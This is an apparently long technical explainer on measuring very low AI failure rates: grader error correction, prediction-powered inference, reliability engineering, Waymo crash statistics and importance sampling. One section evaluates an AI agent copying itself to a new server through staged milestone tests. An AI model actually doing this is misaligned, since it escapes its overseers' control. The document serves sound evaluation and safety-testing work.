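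### Correcting with estimated error rates

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the formula for the observed rate to get the true one:

p = (q − f) / (sensitivity − f)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In practice, the error rates have to come from a calibration set, which is a set of trials that both people and the grader have scored. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes the resulting uncertainty. Written in terms of failures, with h₁ real failures and h₀ non-failures in the calibration set and Se for sensitivity, it is

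[q(1 − q)/n + p²Se(1 − Se)/h₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/h₀] / (Se − f)²

Adding automatically graded trials shrinks only the first term. For rare failures, the third term, about f/h₀, usually limits precision. With f at 0.001 and p at 0.0001, a relative standard error of 50% requires about 400,000 human-labelled non-failures. People grading trials directly would reach the same precision with 40,000 trials, because that many trials contain about four failures.

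With a small calibration set, the correction can give meaningless results. If the grader wrongly flags 3 of 3,000 known non-failures, the exact 95% interval for its false-positive rate f runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Subtracting values in that range from an observed rate of 0.11% gives estimates of the true rate from 0.09% to below zero.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relationship to test whether a failure rate is below a limit L. They convert L into a limit on the observed rate, f + (Se − f)L, and make it stricter to allow for uncertainty in the estimated error rates. They also prove, for large samples, when this test has more power than one that uses the human labels alone. For rare failures, their condition simplifies to approximately

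Se² > (L/p)² Se(1 − Se) + f/p

If the grader misses nothing, f must therefore be smaller than the true failure rate. If it raises no false flags and the true rate is half the limit, it must catch more than 80% of failures. The grader in the running example fails the first requirement because its f is ten times the true failure rate. Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximations may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest that Clopper–Pearson bounds might improve them.

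Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the estimated false-positive rate, f, reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. At that threshold, a true doubling would appear as a ratio of 1.9 if the grader had perfect sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues also distrust sudden increases until someone has rechecked the most influential flags, because errors in labelling rare content mostly push the measured rate upwards.

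### Combining automatic and human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a large set of automatic labels with a smaller set of human ones. The basic version averages the automatic labels over the large set, then adds the average of human label minus automatic label in the small set. A refined version, PPI++, gives the automatic labels less weight when they are less informative. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately, but the human-labelled trials must be a random sample from each condition.

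Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the number of human labels this method needs to detect a ratio of two rates. With equal numbers of human labels in both conditions and many more automatic ones, the number per condition is

(z_α/2 + z_β)² / (ln R)² × [(1 − p0)(1 − r₀²)/p0 + (1 − p1)(1 − r₁²)/p1]

Here p1 is the failure rate in the tested condition, and r₀ and r₁ are the correlations between human and automatic labels in the two conditions. If the automatic labels are useless, both correlations are zero and the formula becomes the ordinary one for human labels alone. If r² is the same in both conditions, the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction r².

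For rare failures, r² is approximately the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are real failures. In the running example, r² is 0.09 in the reference condition and 0.17 in the tested one. Detecting the doubling then requires about 217,000 human labels per condition, compared with 245,000 without a grader. A much better grader, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.999%, reduces this to about 43,000.

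Rechecking 560 flags takes far less work, but it gives the right ratio only if the grader misses the same share of failures in both conditions. Most of the human labels in the prediction-powered design are needed to avoid that assumption. The figure of 43,000 is only a rough guide, because that many trials would contain about four failures in the reference condition, too few for the normal approximation. Chen and colleagues tested the ratio formula with event rates of 20% to 40%.

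In the medical examples, too, the number of labels saved depended on how common the outcome was. For a comparison of two common types of pancreatic cell, a model with an r² of 0.97 reduced the number of labels required from 785 to 325, with only 500 additional unlabelled cells. For melanoma, present in 1.8% of skin images, the best model reduced the number only from 1,334 to 1,296. That model ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless image 83% of the time, but its r² was below 0.05.

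### Asking the same grader again

Evaluators often run a model grader several times and take the majority verdict. This removes random errors, but not errors the grader repeats. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured how much independent information the extra ratings provide. Seven open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model rated each item ten times at a temperature of 0.7, under three versions of the prompt, for a total of 52,500 ratings.

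On the 150 items from a benchmark called VerifyBench, the correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93. Zhang and Martinez calculated it separately for correct and incorrect answers, so the agreement doesn't simply reflect the difference between them. Based on the design effect, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated model under the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise this number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

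They also simulated graders that were each right about 86% of the time. When the errors were independent, a majority of ten ratings was right 99.6% of the time. When the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the majority was right 86.7% of the time, barely better than a single rating.

Under the beta-binomial model, if the false-flag rate f is 0.1% and the errors are independent, taking the majority of three ratings lowers it to 0.0003%. With a correlation of 0.7, it falls only to about 0.095%. The models in the study made errors far more often than 0.1% of the time, so the correlation between very rare false flags could be different.

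A grader's consistency is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that estimates error rates from repeated ratings without human labels, assuming that errors are independent. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. A different grader can add more information if it makes different mistakes. At Pinterest, a majority vote among three language models typically missed fewer violations and raised fewer false flags than a single model.

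### Graders whose errors differ between conditions

When the grader's error rates differ between conditions, equal failure rates can look different. Suppose a deadline leaves the true failure rate at 0.01% but makes the system's answers terser, which raises the grader's false positive rate, f, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The observed rates are then 0.11% and 0.21%, an apparent ratio of 1.9. With 26,000 trials per condition, an evaluator has about an 80% chance of finding this difference significant, and more trials only increase that chance.

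Differences in sensitivity have a similar effect. Without false flags, the observed ratio equals the true ratio R times the sensitivity in the tested condition divided by the sensitivity in the reference condition. A grader that catches 90% of failures under a deadline and 60% otherwise turns a true ratio of 1 into 1.5.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged their reasoning without seeing their final answers. Gemma was wrong on 23.4% of the questions and Qwen on 28.2%, a ratio of 0.83. The judge's verdicts put the rates at 30.1% and 17.4%, a ratio of 1.73. In the calibration data, the judge had wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's.

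Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen alone widened that gap to 33 points. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points.

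A test for whether error rates differ can also miss a difference that matters. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the 95% interval for the difference in the judge's overall quality included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

For rare failures, testing whether the grader's errors differ between conditions can require as large a sample as the original comparison. To detect a rise in the false-positive rate f from 0.1% to 0.2%, people would have to verify about 24,500 non-failures in each condition. They can avoid this by rechecking every flagged trial instead, provided that they don't know which condition it came from, but rechecking doesn't correct for differences in the grader's sensitivity.

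## What failure-free testing can establish about very low rates

By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure. Engineers of aircraft and railway systems faced this problem decades ago, because their industries set limits on failure rates that were too low for any feasible test to confirm.

### One failure in a billion hours

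*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This limit is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. But confirming by testing that a system meets the limit, with 95% confidence, would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

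Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* makes the same argument for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

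The calculation has an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs, because the evidence depends on the number of inputs tested, not the hours of testing. If a system receives one input a month in use and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the average wait for the first failure in testing falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli exclude this case because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second.

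Evaluators can run many copies of a language model at once without waiting for users. This makes it feasible, for short answers, to run three million trials, which is enough to put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate if none of them fail. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run costs $5 to $15, so three million of those would cost $15 million to $45 million. A limit of one in a billion takes 3 billion trials, more than the 2.5 billion messages that ChatGPT reportedly receives in a day, and people or software would have to grade every one.

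According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a system that has never failed will keep running. Suppose it fails at a constant rate λ per hour, so the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). If an observer starts with a uniform prior on λ, the posterior density after t hours without a failure is te^(−λt), and the chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

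∫ te^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is ½. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. An observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

The result for separate trials is almost the same. With a uniform prior on the failure rate, the chance that the next m trials all succeed after n trials without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 trials without a failure, the chance of a million uses without one is 0.3%.

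Changing the prior helps much only if the new prior is already concentrated on very low failure rates. With the Jeffreys prior, a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 3t hours instead of t, which is little help when the target is a million times t. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000. Under an exponential prior for λ, that person must have believed before the test that the system had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failure.

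### Debugging and backup systems

Developers usually repair a system after each failure, which makes it more reliable. But the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

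Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs to the level their flight example requires. Even for the program that improved fastest, the last fault developers would have to remove would take about 45,000 years to appear.

A second approach is to build several versions of a system, so that one can catch another's failures. Their joint failure rate equals the product of their individual rates only if they fail independently. Experiments with separately written programs have found a smaller benefit than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time on the same 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Each fails 0.1% of the time overall, but they fail together once in 10,000 uses, 100 times as often as multiplying the rates predicts. Showing that two safeguards are independent enough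 for a very low joint rate would require the same enormous test.

### Self-driving cars in 2016 and 2026

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies these calculations to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a fleet would have to drive to support three kinds of claim about each rate at 95% confidence.

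| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate estimated to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock made these estimates. They concluded that companies couldn't establish safety by test-driving before release, and recommended pilot programmes and rules that change as evidence arrives.

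Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The error is small for a 20% improvement, where the fleet would have about 100 deaths, but large for a much safer fleet. If the death rate were 80% lower than for human drivers, their formula would put the required test distance at about 177 million miles, less than the 275 million needed with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

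Waymo runs driverless taxis in five American areas, and by June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers on similar streets. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it has published, and the intervals are calculated as if the human crash rates were known.

| Crash type | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
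|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain reductions this large. An independent IIHS study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used an earlier 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

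Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Fatal crashes are a subset of the three crashes in the last row, so Waymo had between zero and three, unless one was left out because its police report was missing. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's fatal crash rate is therefore between 1.1 and 2.9 per 100 million miles, which is not below the human rate of 1.09 deaths. The comparison is rough, since a crash can kill more than one person and the national rate includes motorways.

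A single death would not show that the cars are dangerous either, because a fleet with one fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 271 million miles. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths plausible, but to infer it we have to assume that serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal when a Waymo car is involved.

Waymo also pools its miles across software versions, so its results describe an average over those versions. They apply to the next version only if that version is at least as safe.

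### Using earlier evidence

The post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a system safety mailing list, criticizes Kalra and Paddock on the grounds that few developers begin testing in complete ignorance. Nobody would develop a self-driving car without precautions that justify some confidence in it, so the practical question is how much driving adds to that confidence.

An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to interpret failure-free tests without specifying a complete prior. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.01%. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

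Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.01%, because among the rates the assessor believes in, this one makes a clean test least likely. It puts the other 10% just above 0.1%, where a system that breaks the limit has the best chance of passing. After n clean trials, the odds that the system meets the limit are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.9999/0.999)^n

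For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1, which takes 830 failure-free trials instead of the usual 2,995. A system with a 0.01% failure rate gets through all 830 trials without a failure 92% of the time, and a system with a rate just above 0.1% does so 44% of the time.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean trials needed | Chance that a system just over 0.1% passes |
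|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 | 4% |
| 70% | 2,330 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,730 | 18% |
| 90% | 830 | 44% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

The main objection to the method, as the last column shows, is that its conclusion depends mostly on the prior. In the 90% case, the assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1, and the test only multiplies them by 2.1. If the evidence before testing had justified only 50% confidence, the same 830 trials would leave the assessor 68% confident. The method protects against bad assumptions about the rest of the prior, but not against inflated initial confidence.

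That figure is hard to justify for a new system. One possible basis is the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, then starting from a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes therefore give 90%. But someone would have to know that each of the eight earlier systems had a failure rate of at most 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 failure-free trials or uses per system. The new system would also have to be similar enough to count as another product of the same method, and software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity.

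The result also depends on how the prior belief is stated. An assessor who is 90% confident only that the rate is below 0.1% gains no confidence from failure-free trials. The worst prior consistent with that belief puts all its weight just below and just above 0.1%, where failure-free trials are about equally likely. If a failure occurs, the worst prior can instead put the 90% on a rate of exactly zero. The failure rules out that rate, so confidence that the rate is below 0.1% falls to zero. The assessor then needs a further assumption, such as a lowest believable rate.

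For self-driving cars, 90% prior confidence that the death rate is a tenth of the rate for human drivers would cut the failure-free miles needed from 275 million to 76 million. With the same kind of prior, showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours still takes 830 million hours of testing. The mailing-list post also concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) take a related approach, calculating results for a set of priors and reporting the range. A wide range shows that the conclusion depends on the prior.

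### Testing the stages of a task

Some failures require a system to complete several steps. To copy itself to a new server, for example, an AI agent might have to obtain an account, install software and start a second copy. Evaluators can test each step separately by starting the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones. If every step is hard, the chance of completing all of them is far lower than the upper limit on the chance of completing any single step.

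Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such tests show. Their example comes from a 2024 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones in one task. If the milestones have success probabilities p₁ to p₄, the chance of forty failures is

((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄))^10

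For 97.5% confidence, the calculation keeps every combination of probabilities that gives this record at least a 2.5% chance. Among these, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when all four probabilities equal 8.8%. This limits the chance of passing all four milestones in a row to at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. An evaluator running the whole task would need about 61,000 runs without a success to support the same limit.

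An agent in use can try many times, so the total risk also depends on what a failed attempt costs. Each attempt here is one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. With B attempts, such a sequence can begin in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most

(B − 3) × p₁p₂p₃p₄

This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation, which is less cautious, extends the limit to 185.

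If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the four successes can fall anywhere among the attempts. Ten attempts contain 210 sets of four positions but only seven runs of four in a row. The highest chance of completion consistent with the test is about 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven, so the same record supports a 1% limit for at most ten attempts. With many attempts and a risk that is still very small, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk if failures restart the task, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

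The difference grows with the number of attempts. For a million attempts and a limit of 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' method needs about 1,200 failure-free results when every failure restarts the task, and about 16 million when progress is kept after a failure.

These limits depend on strong assumptions. The agent has to pass every milestone in order, with no alternative route, and a failure has to erase as much progress as the calculation assumes. Test results at each milestone must be independent and have a fixed success probability. Most importantly, the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test provides no evidence for this last assumption.

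A hidden common cause is enough to invalidate the 1 in 16,600 figure. Suppose that in 8.8% of deployments the agent has some piece of knowledge that lets it pass every milestone, and in the rest it passes none. The agent still passes each milestone test from a fresh start 8.8% of the time, but it also completes the whole task in 8.8% of deployments, and needs only four attempts to do so. Without any assumption about dependence, forty clean milestone results establish no more than forty failed runs of the whole task would.

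The assumption can also fail if the agent learns from its attempts or reaches a milestone in a more favourable state than the one evaluators prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who reported that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The 169-attempt limit is therefore much weaker evidence than its 97.5% confidence level suggests, unless evaluators have separate reason to believe that the tests match real use.

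### Tested inputs and actual inputs

Every bound so far applies to inputs drawn from the tested distribution. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. Let d(x) be the probability of input x in the test, u(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the system's chance of failing on it. The two failure rates are

tested rate = Σ d(x)f(x)

rate in use = Σ u(x)f(x)

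A test gives no information about f(x) for inputs that occur in use but never in the test. If such inputs make up 1% of use and the system fails on all of them, it can pass any number of trials and still fail 1% of the time in use.

Inputs that are merely rare in the test cause a similar problem. Suppose long conversations make up 0.1% of test prompts but 5% of use, and the system fails on 2% of them but never on other inputs. Its failure rate in the test is 0.002%, so it has a 94% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Its failure rate in use is 0.1%, fifty times higher.

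To carry a bound over to use, the evaluator has to assume something about how the two distributions are related. One sufficient assumption is that no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test. Since u(x) is then at most c × d(x) for every input,

rate in use ≤ c × tested rate

With c = 50, the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean trials becomes a bound of 5% in use. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 150,000 clean trials. Importance sampling, covered in the next section, uses the ratio u(x)/d(x) itself to correct the estimate, but evaluators often don't know that ratio for future users.

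An evaluator can also divide inputs into types, bound the failure rate for each, and weight the bounds by each type's share of use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues weight task types this way because a benchmark can't establish a model's reliability for users whose tasks differ from the benchmark's. The weights correct for a different mix of types, but the evaluator still has to assume that test prompts represent real prompts within each type. They also assume that every task starts in a fresh session, so their method doesn't cover agents that carry memory between tasks.

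Results can vary a lot by setting, even for one system. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, partly because the human crash rate is much higher in San Francisco. Its cities get almost no snow, and the published comparison leaves out motorways. The cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), which summarizes a report in the *Los Angeles Times*. More miles in the same cities will narrow the intervals for those cities but provide little evidence about driving on an icy motorway.

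## Importance sampling and extrapolation for very low rates

Importance sampling and extrapolation can estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing. With importance sampling, an evaluator tests more often where failures are likely and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling, which can greatly reduce the number of trials. Extrapolation predicts failures in much larger samples than the evaluator has tested. Both methods rely on assumptions that ordinary testing doesn't need.

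### The estimator and its variance

As in the previous section, u(x) is the probability of input x in use, d(x) is its probability in the test, and f(x) is the system's chance of failing on it. The evaluator chooses d(x), which is called the sampler below, and gives each failure the weight w(x) = u(x)/d(x). If the test draws an input ten times as often as it occurs in use, a failure on that input counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of trials:

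p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)yᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if trial i fails and 0 if it passes. The estimate is unbiased because the average of each term is the true rate:

Σ d(x)f(x) × u(x)/d(x) = Σ u(x)f(x) = p

The d(x) cancels only where it is nonzero, so the sampler must be able to draw every input on which the system can fail in use.

The variance of the estimate is p(w̄ − p)/n, where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that occur in use. In ordinary sampling every weight is 1, so the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of trials needed by a factor of (1 − p)/(w̄ − p), or roughly 1/w̄ when w̄ is much larger than p.

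In the population used earlier, one prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.1 and the rest never fail, so p is 0.1%. Suppose the evaluator can recognise the prompts that can fail and draws half of the trials from them. Each failure then has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Reaching a relative standard error of 10% takes about 1,900 trials, each on a new prompt, instead of about 100,000. The precision still depends on the number of failures, about 95 here, but about one trial in 20 now fails instead of one in 1,000.

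### Failures that the sampler never visits

An importance sampling estimate can have a narrow confidence interval even when the sampler misses most of the failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.05%. Inputs of a known kind make up 1% of use and fail 1% of the time, which contributes 0.01%. The other 0.04% comes from inputs that nobody has noticed and on which the system always fails. An evaluator who draws 10,000 trials from the known kind alone will see about 100 failures and estimate the overall rate at 0.01%, with a 95% interval from 0.008% to 0.012%. This estimate is a fifth of the true rate, and more trials of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

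A common safeguard, defensive sampling, draws a share λ of the trials from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and the estimate is unbiased again. But it can still be too low in most experiments. With λ = 10%, the 10,000 trials contain on average 0.4 failures of the unnoticed kind. In 67% of experiments they contain none, and the estimate stays near 0.01%. If one appears, it has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.11%, more than twice the true rate.

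Importance sampling also doesn't help rule out unknown failures. If no single input is common, then for any sampler there is some set of inputs that makes up a share p of use but at most a share p of the test, because both sets of shares add up to 1. If the system fails only on that set, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is at least (1 − p)^n, which is the chance in ordinary testing. So an upper bound can't be lower than about 3/n if it has to hold wherever the failures are. In the example, only about 1,000 of the 10,000 trials come from the original distribution, so they support a bound of 0.3% on unnoticed failures, compared with 0.03% if all the trials had come from it.

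### Learning which inputs fail

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to learn the sampler. They wrote nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 variants, and tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each trial was a majority vote among K answers to the same problem and failed if the vote was wrong or tied. To save computation, they stored 16 to 40 answers to each problem and drew the votes from those.

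The failures were highly concentrated on particular values. On a template about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures came from problems with one part water, where it tended to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. On a template about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. On a template about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures came from fields with an area of 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

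The cross-entropy method finds such patterns in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of problems, at first with every value of every parameter equally likely.
2. Keep the failures and calculate, for each parameter, the weighted share of failures at each value.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix the result with the original distribution.

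If all failures share one value from the start, ten rounds move the sampler about 65% of the way towards always drawing it. A round without failures leaves the sampler unchanged, so the first failures have to be found by ordinary sampling. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 10,000 problems have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

Kim and colleagues aim for a sampler proportional to u(x)f(x), which they describe as having the lowest variance. That is true if every input either always fails or always passes. If outcomes vary between runs, minimizing the variance gives a sampler proportional to u(x)√f(x) instead. The difference is small here because a majority vote pushes each problem's failure probability towards 0 or 1.

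The table gives some of the failure rates and savings they report when 10% of the final sampler is the original distribution. The saving is the number of trials ordinary sampling needs for an interval of the same width, divided by the number importance sampling needs, including its learning rounds.

| Model | Template | Answers per vote | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 times |
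| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Length of a fish | 4 | 0.15% | 3.7 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Length of a fish | 16 | 0.061% | 16 times |
| gpt-oss-20b | Coloured balls | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Popcorn | 16 | 2.6% | None |

Most savings were between 1 and 17 times, and the saving of 156 times is an outlier that the variance formula helps to explain. If 81% of failures share a value and the sampler draws the other 19% no more often than usual, w̄ is at least 0.19 and the saving can't exceed about five times. Voting over more answers removed Gemini's scattered errors on the fruit template, and with 16 answers nearly all the remaining failures had an area of 35. Kim and colleagues expect smaller savings when a model answers only once, which is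 how most people use these models.

The savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues took them from the best combinations of settings and kept only settings whose 99% intervals contained a reference value in 98% to 100% of repetitions. The reference value came from a billion simulated votes, which an evaluator with a new system wouldn't have.

They left out nine of the 27 pairs of model and template because those pairs had produced no failures on 100,000 problems, so the method is untested where failures are rarest. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, well above the 0.001% that "five nines" refers to. For pairs without failures, they give an upper bound of 0.00053%, calculated from a million votes, but those votes reuse the stored answers. For Qwen with 16 answers per vote, there are only enough stored answers for one independent vote per problem. That makes 100,000 independent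 votes, which support a bound of 0.0053%.

The method requires running the model on chosen inputs, but not access to its internals. The user must also know how often each input occurs in use, which is easy for a template but hard for real users' prompts. When there are failures, the method gives an estimate with a normal-approximation interval, not a guaranteed upper bound.

### Ratios from reweighted trials

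Importance sampling can also make comparisons much cheaper. The variance of the log ratio is the sum of the two relative variances:

(w̄₀/p0 − 1)/n + (w̄₁/(Rp0) − 1)/n

If half of the trials in the earlier population use prompts that can fail, w̄ is 0.02 in both conditions. If a deadline doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the variance is 28/n, and detecting the doubling with 80% power takes about 460 trials per condition instead of 24,500. The expected numbers of failures, 23 and 46, are almost the same as in the ordinary design.

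On the fish template, with 16 answers per vote, Kim and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 0.061% for Qwen and 0.025% for gpt-oss. Their published intervals imply a ratio of 2.4, with a 99% interval from about 2.2 to 2.6. A million ordinary trials per model would give a wider interval, from about 2.0 to 2.9.

A sampler learned only from failures in the reference condition can miss the effect the evaluator is looking for. Suppose the known kind of failure has a rate of 0.01% in both conditions, but a deadline also causes a new kind with a rate of 0.02%. The true ratio is 3, but a sampler that produces only the known kind gives an estimate of 1. The evaluator should therefore learn the sampler from failures in both conditions and keep a share of ordinary trials in each. If the sampler misses some kinds of failure but the condition multiplies the rate of every kind by the same factor, the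 estimated ratio is still right, even though both estimated rates are too low.

### Rare answers to a single query

Importance sampling can also be applied to a model's answers instead of its inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They first showed how much risk testers can miss by checking only one answer per query. They put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training, and generated 10,000 answers to each request. A small trained model graded the answers.

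| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | After 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Different sampling settings could explain part of the increase, because the single answers always used the most likely next word and the 10,000 answers used a temperature of 1. Grading errors could also contribute. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of the 10,000 answers for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The low figure for Olmo suggests the grader makes fewer errors than that. If its false-flag rate is the same for every request, that rate can be at most about 1 in 50,000 on Olmo's answers, though it may be higher for other models.

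To estimate these probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues sampled from a version of the model altered to fail more often. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

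The sampler must stay close to the original model, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 200 tokens, the log weight then has a variance of 2. If its distribution is roughly normal, 1,000 weighted answers are equivalent to about 135 equally weighted ones (1,000/e²). With a standard deviation of 0.2 per token, the variance is 8, and the 1,000 answers are equivalent to less than one equally weighted answer.

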